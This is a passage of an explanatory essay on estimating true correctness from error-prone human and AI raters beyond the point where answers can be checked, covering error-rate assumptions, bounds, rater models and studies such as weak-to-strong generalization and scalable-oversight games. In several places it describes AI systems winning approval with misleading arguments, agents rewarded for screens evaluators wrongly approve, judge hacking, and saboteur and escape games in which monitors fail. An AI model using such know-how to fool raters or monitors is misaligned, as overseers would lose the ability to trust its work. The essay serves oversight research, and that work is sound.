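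The dataset had 7,560 tasks, and Sumyk and Kosovan set a third of them aside to measure the evaluator's errors against true outcomes. The error rates differed between macOS, Windows and Linux, so they measured a and r separately for each operating system and turned each verdict into a score with the formula above. Success rates on three public benchmarks, with a separate agent for each system, were as follows:

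| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Correction added 5.1 points on average, but it is unclear why. If a and r are constant within an operating system, the correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by another, so the same behaviour still earns the most. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, such a rescaling makes no difference to their kind of training. The gain may come from how the size of the rewards affects learning in practice. The theoretical case for correction is stronger when one agent learns all three systems, because correction then stops the evaluator's leniency on one system from distorting the comparison with another, but it added only 1.6 points in that setting.

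So the study is weak evidence that correction removes bias, but it better illustrates how to narrow an assumption of constant error. A single pair of error rates would have been wrong across all operating systems, so Sumyk and Kosovan assumed that the rates were constant within each one. They suggest going further and measuring the rates for each type of task or application. They also warn that the rates may drift during training, as the agent improves and reaches screens unlike those used for calibration. This drift seems likely to be harmful, since rewarding the agent for the evaluator's approval also rewards it for reaching screens that the evaluator wrongly approves.

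### What happens when the true error is higher

Suppose that raters have a symmetric error rate of 0.1 on competition proofs, and that a lab uses this rate to correct their labels on a batch of arguments about open problems. In fact, 90% of the arguments are right. If the raters' true error rate on these arguments is 0.4, they approve 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of them, and the corrected estimate of the share that are right is (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%. If the true error rate is 0.6, they approve 42% and the corrected estimate is 40%, so the lab concludes that most of the arguments are wrong even though 90% are right.

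In general, for symmetric error,

estimate − ½ = (q − ½) × (1 − 2e_true) / (1 − 2e_assumed).

When the true error rate is higher than the assumed rate but below one half, the estimate is too close to 50%. When the true error rate is above one half, the estimate is on the wrong side of 50%. The table gives the results for an assumed error rate of 0.1.

| True error rate | Estimate when 90% are right | Estimate when 10% are right |
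|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |

The last column is more worrying for safety because the mistake there makes a bad system look better. With a true error rate of 0.6, a system that is right one time in ten appears to be right more than half the time.

The estimate is wrong because the lab uses the wrong error rate, not because the error rate is high. A lab that knew the true rate of 0.6 could put it into the formula and get the correct answer, (0.42 − 0.6)/(−0.2) = 90%. Checking for impossible estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake here. More ratings make matters worse in one respect, because they make the wrong estimate look precise. With 10,000 independent ratings and a true error rate of 0.4, the estimate would be 60% with a margin of about 1.2 points, although it would be 30 points too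 low.

In the symmetric case the correction does little harm, since the raw approval rate of 58% was no better than the corrected 60%. When error is lopsided, correcting can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose raters are strict on competition proofs, with a = 0.05 and r = 0.3, but deferential on open problems, with a = 0.4 and r = 0.05. If half of the arguments on open problems are right, raters approve 67.5% of them. The correction still compensates for the strictness seen on competition proofs, so it raises the estimate to 96%.

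A model trained with a corrected loss makes the same mistake. In the symmetric example, it would learn to give hard arguments a 60% chance of being right when the true chance is 90%, and it would rank them below easy arguments whose true chance is 70%. Its yes-or-no answers would not change as long as the true error rate stayed below one half.

### Slips and misunderstandings

A constant error rate is plausible when the cause of the errors has nothing to do with the content. A rater who clicks the wrong button on 2% of arguments will probably do so at the same rate on easy and hard ones. Fatigue can work the same way if easy and hard arguments arrive in random order, because hard ones are then no more likely to come at the end of a long day.

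Even slips occur at the same rate on easy and hard tasks only if the rater has one chance to slip per verdict. A rater who misreads one page in a hundred has a 2% chance of misreading at least one page of a two-page argument and an 87% chance with a 200-page one. Harder arguments tend to be longer, so careless reading alone would make error rise with difficulty.

Errors from misunderstanding, however, increase with difficulty. Suppose raters misclick 3% of the time when they can follow an argument, and guess when they can't. If they can follow 86% of competition proofs, their error rate there is about 0.1. If they can follow only 20% of the arguments on open problems, it is about 0.4, as in the example above. Guessing alone can't push the error rate above one half. That happens only if raters are misled, meaning that they think they have followed an argument but reach the wrong verdict because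 of something in it.

Like Menon and colleagues, Berthon and colleagues expect more human error on harder examples, and they point out that a fixed table of error rates contains no information about individual examples. They instead attach a confidence score to every label, equal to the probability that the label is correct. Mathematicians could easily report how sure they are, but if their scores were accurate, the scores would already give q for each argument, with no need for a or r. We would then be assuming that raters' confidence stays accurate past the verification limit, where nobody can check that either.

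A lab could also try to make the assumption true by giving harder arguments to better raters. Organisers already do this when they choose specialists rather than former olympiad contestants to referee research in algebraic geometry. This may well keep error from rising much for a while. But the lab couldn't tell whether the extra expertise exactly offset the extra difficulty, and for advanced enough mathematics there are no better raters to hire.

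### A test on photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether human errors depend only on the true class, though with photographs. They paid workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The true categories were known, so they could see every mistake. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, is the one in which Zhu and colleagues later found so few images without a usable signal.

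The researchers took all the images of one category, such as deer, and used a neural network's features to group them into five clusters of similar-looking pictures. If errors depended only on the category, workers would mislabel deer in the same proportions in every cluster. For comparison, the researchers generated artificial labels with the same average error rates but no dependence on the picture, and these looked nearly the same across clusters. The human labels differed between clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that errors depend only on the category (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

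A p-value that small shows that the dependence is real but doesn't measure its size. The effect on training gives a better idea of that. In the noisiest version of the data, a network with the forward correction was 7.1 points less accurate when it learned from human labels than from artificial ones with the same average error rates. The gap was 9.0 points for a network without any correction, so the correction did not cause it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the corrected network did about equally well with either kind of label.

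The test also checked whether errors varied with an image's appearance, not its difficulty. Errors could vary between clusters of deer images and still have the same average rate on easy and hard images. The raw counts are more relevant to difficulty. A single worker was wrong about 17.7% of the time. If every image had carried that same risk and workers had erred independently, 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label out of three. Only 40% did, so the errors were concentrated on particular images. Some of this concentration comes from differences between categories, since workers often confused trucks with cars, but it would also be expected if some images were harder than others.

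Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human errors more easily than artificial ones. They attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, which gives the errors a pattern that a network can learn.

### Equal error rates, different students

Whether errors follow a learnable pattern matters a great deal. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of human raters. They trained a strong model, the student, on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the performance gap between the two it recovered. The models, up to GPT-4, are long out of date, but one experiment in an appendix isolates the issue unusually well.

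For each of several language tasks, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that had the same error rate but differed in where the errors were. One set had the weak model's own mistakes. To make each of the others, they flipped some of the true labels, choosing either random examples, the longest, the shortest, those where a strong model trained on true answers was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. Students trained on different sets performed very differently. They often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but quickly learned to copy the errors when these were on the longest examples.

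A correction that uses only the overall error rate would treat all six sets alike. The set with errors on the longest examples is a fair model of the verification limit. If length stands in for difficulty and the error rate is 20%, every label is right on the shortest 80% of examples and wrong on the rest. A trusted subset of short examples would have an estimated error rate of zero, so the correction would leave the labels unchanged.

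Two more of their experiments suggest that imitation is the cause. When they built a student that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor, but it did much better when the mistakes were random and equally frequent. They also added the weak model's answer to the text of every question, which made copying trivial. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues expected superhuman models to be very good at imitating human raters, which would make their main results too optimistic.

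Later theory separates errors that more data can overcome from errors that it can't. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples fitted them perfectly and stayed about as accurate as its supervisor, while a student trained on 2,000 examples surpassed its supervisor. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on systematically biased labels doesn't converge on the truth however much data there is.

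Patterned errors are not always worse than random ones. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) had an AI model label medical images, then compared its real errors with random errors at the same rate. They scored students by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Real errors lowered AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors on tissue slides and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on photographs of skin. On chest X-rays, however, AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher with real errors than with random ones. The labelling model could tell only normal scans from abnormal ones, but that distinction still carried information about many separate diseases. Someone who knows only the error rate therefore can't tell whether a model's errors are more or less harmful than random ones.

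Xu and colleagues also found that weak labels stopped helping once there were enough expert labels. On the tissue slides, adding weak labels improved the student until there were about 100 expert labels, and made it worse after that. On the skin photographs, the turning point came at 20 to 50 expert labels. Their rule of thumb is to add weak labels only if a model trained on expert labels alone scores below the weak labeller. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons. It can work with as few as 10 trusted labels, but they have to come from the same task, and open problems have no trusted labels.

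## Assuming that error grows with difficulty

Few mathematicians would expect raters to judge a 200-page argument about an open problem as reliably as a competition proof. The growing-error assumption allows for this by letting a and r rise or stay the same as arguments get harder, but not fall. Constant error is the special case in which both stay the same, so growing error is the weaker assumption. It is easier to believe, but less follows from it.

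### Which error is supposed to grow

People who say that error grows with difficulty often mean that the share of all verdicts that are wrong grows. That share is rq + a(1 − q), so it depends on the fraction of arguments that are right (q) as well as on how often raters reject right arguments (r) and approve wrong ones (a). Suppose r is 5% and a is 40% at every difficulty. If 90% of the easy arguments are right, 8.5% of the verdicts on them are wrong. If only 20% of the hard arguments are right, 33% of the verdicts on them are wrong, even though r and a have not changed.

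Total error can also fall while raters get worse. If a stays at 0.05 and r rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the share of right arguments drops from 90% to 20%, total error falls from 27.5% to 12%. The growing-error assumption therefore applies to a and r, which describe only the rater.

Even a and r can move in opposite directions. Raters who become suspicious of anything they can't follow might go from a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 to a = 0.1 and r = 0.5. They approve fewer wrong arguments, but their informativeness falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The deferential raters of the previous section went from a = 0.05 and r = 0.3 to a = 0.4 and r = 0.05. They rejected fewer right arguments but also became less informative. Both groups violate the assumption because one of their error rates fell. A weaker version, that a + r never falls, would cover both groups.

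AI judges show a similar split. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A problem counted as harder the less often the models solved it. On harder problems, the judges rejected correct solutions more often, but the rate at which they approved wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct solution.

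False approval depended much more on which model had written the solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by a weak model and 83% of those by a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models built consistent arguments on an early mistake. The judges were machines, but the result suggests that a scale based on how hard a problem is to solve can miss most of what makes a wrong solution hard to reject.

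A usable difficulty scale has to be based on things people can observe, such as an argument's length or the time experts spend on it, so the assumption that error grows with difficulty can be false. Defining difficulty as whatever raises the rater's error rates would make the assumption true by definition, but then nobody could place an argument about an open problem on the scale without already knowing the error rates for such arguments. The assumption also differs from Menon and colleagues' boundary-consistent noise, in which error depends on how close q is to one half.

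### A range instead of a number

Economists have worked out what follows from assuming an inequality instead of an equality. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, summarise bounds they published in 2000. One application was the effect of schooling on wages. Researchers often assumed that people who differed in some personal or family attribute would earn the same on average if they had equal schooling. Manski and Pepper assumed only that groups ranked higher on the attribute would earn no less on average.

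Before any such assumption, the data give each group a range of possible values. The inequality lets us tighten these ranges in two ways:

- The minimum for a group is the highest minimum found in that group or any group ranked below it.
- The maximum is the lowest maximum found in that group or any group ranked above it.

For raters, the groups are levels of difficulty and the unknown value is the error rate. Trusted answers give the error rate at each level below the verification limit. Past the limit, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100% without this assumption. If error grows with difficulty, the highest rate measured below the limit is a minimum for every level above it. The maximum stays at 100%, because lowering it would require error rates for even harder arguments, which nobody has measured.

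Suppose raters approve 70% of the arguments at some difficulty past the limit, and their error is symmetric and known to be at least 0.2. The basic equation gives q = (0.7 − e)/(1 − 2e), with these results:

| Error rate e | Implied q |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 100% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 30% |

So q is either between 83% and 100% or between 0% and 30%. The middle rows are impossible because raters who err between 30% and 70% of the time can't approve as much as 70% of the items they rate. Assuming that error grows raises the minimum of the upper range from 70% to 83%, but it doesn't determine which range is right, since an increase in error from 0.2 to 0.8 also fits the assumption. To rule out the lower range, we need to assume separately that error stays below one half.

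With that addition, the constant-error correction becomes a cautious estimate for any batch that most raters approve, since the 83% it gives is also the minimum. The journal that wanted arguments with at least a 90% chance of being right can act without knowing e. At e = 0.2, a 90% chance corresponds to 74% approval, and a higher e would only raise q for the same approval rate, so any argument with at least 74% approval qualifies.

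The assumption also makes some rankings reliable. If most raters approve each of two arguments and the harder one has the higher approval rate, the harder one is more likely to be right. We can't tell which is more likely to be right when the easier one has the higher rate.

The range for q is widest when the raters are nearly split. At 52% approval, q could be anywhere from 53% to 100%. At 80% approval, q has to be 100%. Approval above 80% is impossible under the lab's assumptions, so a lab that saw 85% approval past the limit would know that one of them was false.

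Sampling error can make the range look narrower than it is. Suppose a lab measures error at three difficulties, with 100 trusted arguments at each, and the true rate is 20% at all three. The highest measured rate will average about 23%, because the highest is usually too high by chance. Using that rate instead of 20% would raise the minimum q from 83% to 87%. Manski and Pepper warn of this bias and describe a correction for it.

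### When the two error rates differ

Symmetry did much of the work in that example. Take the rater with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 below the limit, and again suppose 70% approval past it. The range for q now depends on which rate is allowed to grow:

| What can grow past the limit | Range for q |
|---|---|
| Neither rate | 67% |
| Only false rejection | 67% to 100% |
| Only false approval | 0% to 67% |
| Both rates | 0% to 100% |

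The constant-error estimate of 67% is a minimum in one case and a maximum in another. When both rates can grow, even requiring informativeness to stay positive doesn't narrow the range. The possibilities still include the misled rater described at the start, with a = 0.65 and r = 0.10, for whom q was 20%.

Assuming that error grows with difficulty gives only minimum error rates. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a lab that wants to rule out a bad system needs a maximum rate of false approvals. If humans approved at most 50% of wrong arguments (a ≤ 0.5) and rejected at least 10% of right ones (r ≥ 0.1), a 70% approval rate would imply that at least half of the arguments are right. But measurements on tasks that humans can check don't establish that maximum for harder tasks.

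Kreider and Pepper (2002), in *Disability and Employment*, had the same problem with survey data. They wanted to know what share of disabled Americans near retirement age had jobs, but they had only people's own yes-or-no reports of disability, which could be wrong at an unknown rate. Of those who reported a disability, 29.5% were working, compared with 76.5% of everyone else. Without some limit on misreporting, the true rates could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. They had to assume that at least 88% of the reports were accurate just to conclude that disabled people were less likely to work. A similar limit for raters, that at most 12% of verdicts are wrong, would put q between 58% and 82% at 70% approval, but nobody can check that limit on open problems either.

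Combining several inequalities is more promising. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, found that their main inequality achieved little alone but gave fairly tight bounds when combined with two others. For AI-written mathematics, a natural assumption to add is that a system is right no more often on harder problems than on easier ones.

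Suppose that just below the limit, 60% of a system's arguments are right and both error rates are 0.2. Suppose also that past the limit, raters approve 70% of the arguments. At most 60% of the arguments there are right, and raters approve at most 80% of those, so right arguments account for at most 48 of the 70 percentage points. At least 22 points must come from wrong arguments. This means raters approve at least 55% of the wrong arguments, so a majority vote would pass them.

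The lab has learned this without any trusted answers past the limit. But the reasoning holds only if the lab uses the same system on both sides of the limit. It also fails if the system attempts only the open problems that suit it, because its success rate could then rise.

### Item response theory and the guessing floor

To get a single number, a lab has to assume a particular curve for how error rises, fit it where trusted answers exist, and read off its value further along. Psychologists who design tests have long used such curves. In *item response theory*, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question:

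chance of a correct answer = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty))).

The constant k is positive and sets how quickly the chance of a correct answer falls as questions get harder. The *guessing floor*, g, is the chance that someone with no idea answers correctly. It is 25% on a question with four equally tempting options. For a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", the obvious choice is 50%, which means the error rate can approach 50% but never exceed it.

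A test designer has an answer key. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built a related model for labels without one. They called it GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". Each rater has a skill α, each item has a difficulty 1/β, and

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)).

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 1, 62% at difficulty 4 and 52% at difficulty 20. The fitting procedure starts with guesses for the skills and difficulties and uses them to estimate how likely each possible true label is. It then revises the skills and difficulties to match those estimates, and repeats both steps. Skilled raters' labels end up with more weight in the estimates.

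Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers had labelled as either smiles of enjoyment or social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added artificial labellers who tended to give the wrong label, GLAD detected them and reversed their labels, while the majority vote got steadily worse.

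GLAD gives negative skill to labellers who are usually wrong. In the model, on every item, a labeller with negative skill is wrong more often than not and one with positive skill is right more often than not. The model therefore cannot represent an item that good labellers usually get wrong, such as a misleading argument.

Suppose 20 equally skilled raters read a wrong argument and 15 approve it. If the fitted chance of a correct verdict is 75%, each approval multiplies the odds that the argument is right by three, and each rejection divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the final odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong argument. GLAD also lowers its skill estimates for the five raters who spotted the flaw. If all 20 had approved the argument, GLAD would have rated it as easy, because it infers difficulty only from disagreement.

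Whitehill and colleagues note that the true labels of some items can be set in advance, which improves the estimates of the raters' skill. But when arguments are too hard for humans to check, the difficulty of each one still has to be estimated from the raters' verdicts.

Giving the accuracy curve a floor at chance means assuming that raters are never less accurate than chance, the same assumption that removed the lower range in the 70% example. This assumption fits raters who guess but not raters who are misled, and AI systems trained to win approval may produce many misleading arguments. It isn't safe for machine judges either, since Zhou and colleagues found worse-than-chance accuracy on hard natural-language reasoning problems.

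Setting g to zero removes the floor, but error then climbs towards 100% as difficulty rises. On the hardest arguments, doing the opposite of what raters recommend would be almost perfectly reliable, which is hard to believe. A curve that levels off at an error rate of, say, 70% would be more realistic, but a lab could learn where it levels off only from the hardest arguments, for which it has no trusted answers.

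### Three curves through the same points

The table shows how the choice of curve affects the estimates. Suppose a lab measures symmetric error rates of 5%, 10% and 18% at difficulties 1, 2 and 3, and wants the rate at difficulty 6. It could fit a straight line, a logistic (S-shaped) curve that levels off at 50%, or a logistic curve that levels off at 100%. The last column shows the estimate of q if raters approve 55% of the arguments at difficulty 6.

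| | Error at 1 | Error at 2 | Error at 3 | Error at 6 | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 5% | 10% | 18% | | |
| Straight line | 4.5% | 11% | 17.5% | 37% | 69% |
| Logistic capped at one half | 5.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 43% | 87% |
| Uncapped logistic | 5.1% | 9.8% | 18.2% | 65% | 34% |

All three curves fit the measurements to within about one percentage point. With 1,000 trusted arguments at each difficulty, the margin of error at difficulty 2 would be about 1.9 points, but the two logistic curves differ there by only 0.2, so no realistic amount of checking would tell those two apart. Yet one implies that most of the arguments at difficulty 6 are right, and the other that most are wrong.

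The uncapped curve also reverses the majority verdict, because its error passes one half shortly after difficulty 5. Beyond that point, a lab that followed the majority would discard its good arguments and keep its bad ones. The lab could not predict this from results below difficulty 3.

Under the capped curve, the majority is still right, but the estimate of q is fragile. Informativeness at difficulty 6 is only 0.13, so one extra percentage point of approval moves the estimate by about seven points. A lab that trusted the cap would do better to report only that most of the arguments are probably right.

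Fitting a curve also requires a meaningful scale of difficulty, whereas the bounds require only that the arguments be ranked by difficulty. Suppose an argument's difficulty went up by one each time its length doubled, so that difficulties 1, 2, 3 and 6 meant 2, 4, 8 and 64 pages. A lab that measured difficulty in pages and again fitted a straight line to the same data would predict an error rate of 138% at 64 pages.

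Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that researchers use to extend a curve beyond its data. Assuming a specific formula gives a single value, while assuming only a general shape, such as that the curve keeps rising, gives a range. They propose an assumption between these two, which limits how sharply the curve may bend.

### A fitted curve for AI overseers

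The most ambitious attempt to fit such a curve to oversight concerns AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

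The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when it and its opponent have equal ratings, and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. This is the item response curve without a guessing floor, and with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues assume that as a model's general ability increases, its rating follows a line with up to three parts. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when more ability no longer helps. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The full pattern appeared in a simple counting game. For the other games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether to include the flat parts.

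The data came from four games played by 14 language models with Arena scores from 1103 to 1377. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two opposing debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor tries to find sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. The fitted lines differed a good deal between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the saboteur more than the auditor.

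Engels and colleagues then used the lines to predict how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose Guards had a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, and both gained one game point for every point of general ability. A single step against a Houdini 400 points abler would succeed half the time. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. With the best number of steps for each game, they predicted the following success rates for a total gap of 400 points:

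| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate wins half the time, so the predicted judge is barely better than chance at this gap, even though the figure for Debate is far higher than the rest. An overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so the curves for those games can fall much further.

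The predictions also go beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so no experiment covered a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues extended the straight parts of the fitted lines and assumed that they never level off, although their theory included levelling off. In the example above, the result was 37%, 43% or 65% depending on this choice, and these predictions could vary as much.

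An overseer's success rate can fall even when the overseer judges just as well. In Backdoor Code, more capable saboteurs won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the auditor than those of weaker models. The curve for that game therefore reflects growing danger rather than a rising false-approval rate, and a lab that used it to correct an auditor's verdicts would correct too much.

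Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that the games are simplified, that the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and that Arena scores measure ability imperfectly. People have no Arena scores, so a lab that wanted to use the curve for human raters would also have to guess where those raters fall on the scale.

It is also unclear whether the gap in ability is the right variable. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to please AI judges and found that how thoroughly a judge was fooled correlated with its initial accuracy, but twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to separate this from the effect of the gap. If the gap matters, human raters will make more errors as AI systems improve, even on problems no harder than before. If the rater's own accuracy matters most, training better raters would help more, for as long as people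 can be trained to judge the work.

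## Evidence on how human error moves with difficulty

A direct test of the growing-error assumption would have raters judge outputs that can be checked against trusted answers, at several levels of difficulty, and would count false approvals and false rejections separately at each level. Some existing studies measure error at several levels of difficulty, but in people doing a task themselves. Most studies of people judging AI outputs use a single level of difficulty or have no trusted answers. One study of AI answers comes closer, but its participants were mostly non-experts and it didn't include proofs.

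### Blunders in chess endgames

The best evidence that human error grows steadily with difficulty comes from chess. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can identify mistakes without relying on expert opinion. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to score 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 moves by leading tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

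They measured difficulty as the share of available moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. Actual blunders rose smoothly with this share, β, roughly following

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

Here c measures how strongly players favour safe moves over losing ones. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

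| Share of moves that lose ground (β) | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Since c is the same in every row, players in this model tell safe moves from losing ones equally well in dangerous and quiet positions. They make more errors in dangerous positions only because those positions have more losing moves. Something similar may happen when a person reads a longer proof, since each extra step is another chance to miss a flaw.

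Difficulty predicted blunders better than skill did. A player rated 1800 should score about 97% of the points against one rated 1200. Yet 1800-rated players blundered more often than 1200-rated ones when the stronger players' positions had a share of losing moves 20 percentage points higher. In a sample where half of the moves were blunders, features of the position predicted whether a move was a blunder with 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock.

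These results apply only partly to raters, who judge someone else's work rather than choosing a move themselves. A more serious problem is how difficulty was measured. Error rose regularly with the share of losing moves, but calculating that share requires the computer's solution. Past the verification limit, there are no trusted answers from which to build such a scale.

People have some sense of where others will go wrong. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of positions and asked in which one White had blundered. The volunteers were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for a program that used the computer's solutions. Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because they didn't know what to do. A lab could record how long graders take over each argument and check whether slow verdicts are less reliable.

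### Where stronger players do worse

Some endgames turned up thousands of times, so the researchers could compare players of different strengths in exactly the same position. In some of the most common positions, stronger players blundered about as often as weaker ones, and in several they blundered more often. The stronger players had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they weren't giving something up for a later gain.

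This finding is about how error changes with skill, so it doesn't contradict the growing-error assumption, which is about the same raters facing harder tasks. It does contradict the item response curve and GLAD, in which a more able person is more likely to be right on every item. No single difficulty score fits a position where weaker players do better. A lab that sends its hardest arguments to its best mathematicians therefore can't assume they will make fewer mistakes on every argument, although they probably will on average.

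Difficulty also can't be reduced to one number. Where only one move was safe, players blundered more often if the opponent would struggle to punish the blunder. One would expect this, since such a blunder should be harder to notice. But where only one move was losing, players blundered less often if the blunder was hard to punish. Anderson and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

In other fields, error can depend much more on who is answering than it did in chess. Rein and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be hard to answer even with a search engine. People who had a PhD in the subject, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web and spent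 more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. On tasks past the verification limit, even specialists are in the position of these outsiders.

Answering a question is not the same as judging an answer, but a rater can turn one into the other by solving the problem and approving the AI's answer only if the two match. If people's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the *GPQA* figures give these error rates:

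| | False rejection (r) | False approval (a) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, right 65% of the time | 35% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Outsider, right 34% of the time | 66% | 22% | 0.12 |

Both rates are higher for outsiders, which is consistent with error growing past the limit. Their false rejection rate is above one half, so most outsiders would reject right answers. But both inferences assume that raters solve the problem themselves.

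### Accepting wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), participants marked AI models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. Most participants were non-experts recruited online. The questions covered five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as reordering a list. Each task's difficulty score, from 0 to 100, estimated the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it, based on a separate survey of what people expected.

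The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but people didn't reject more answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a hard question and still often accept a wrong answer to it. They found that people accepted few enough wrong answers for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. The addition results fit the growing-error assumption, since checking was reliable only at the easy end. In geography, science and the practical tasks, no level of difficulty was safe, so people already made substantial errors on easy questions.

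The flat rejection rate is harder to reconcile with constant error. Suppose that on easy questions raters approve 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and reject 10% of right ones (r = 0.1), and the model answers 80% of these questions correctly. The raters then approve 78% of the answers. If the model is right on only 40% of the hard questions and the error rates stay the same, approval should fall to 54%. If approval stays at 78%, at most 40 of those 78 points can come from right answers, so at least 38 must come from the 60% of answers that are wrong. That means the raters approve at least 63% of wrong answers on hard questions, more than twice the 30% on easy ones.

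However, false rejection could have either risen or fallen. In this example, r could be anywhere from 0 to 55% on the hard questions. Error rates could also still be the same on easy and hard questions if the raters' verdicts were unrelated to whether the answer was correct even on the easy ones, because their approval rate would then be the same however often the model was right.

The study's models date from 2020 to 2023 and are long outdated, but the findings about people may still hold. A bigger limitation is that the participants were mostly non-experts paid £9 an hour. Mathematicians grading proofs in their own field would presumably be less accepting, at least of arguments they could follow.

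### Deference

A rater who can't follow an argument still knows something about the system that produced it. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time. Raters who know this could approve everything without checking. The table compares them with raters who check every argument, rejecting 10% of the correct ones and approving 10% of the incorrect ones.

| | AI is right | a | r | Approval rate | Wrong verdicts | Informativeness |
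|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters check | 95% | 10% | 10% | 86% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Raters approve everything | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| Raters approve everything | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0 |

If raters check the arguments they can follow and approve all the others, the share of wrong verdicts falls from 10% to 5% as the tasks become too hard for humans to check. By then, the raters approve every argument, whether or not it is correct. A lab that tracked only the share of wrong verdicts would mistakenly conclude that its raters had improved. If the system later became much worse, as in the last row, the approval rate would still be 100%.

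Deference therefore violates the growing-error assumption, because false rejection falls from 10% to zero. It still satisfies the weaker version, that a + r never falls, because the sum rises from 0.2 to 1.

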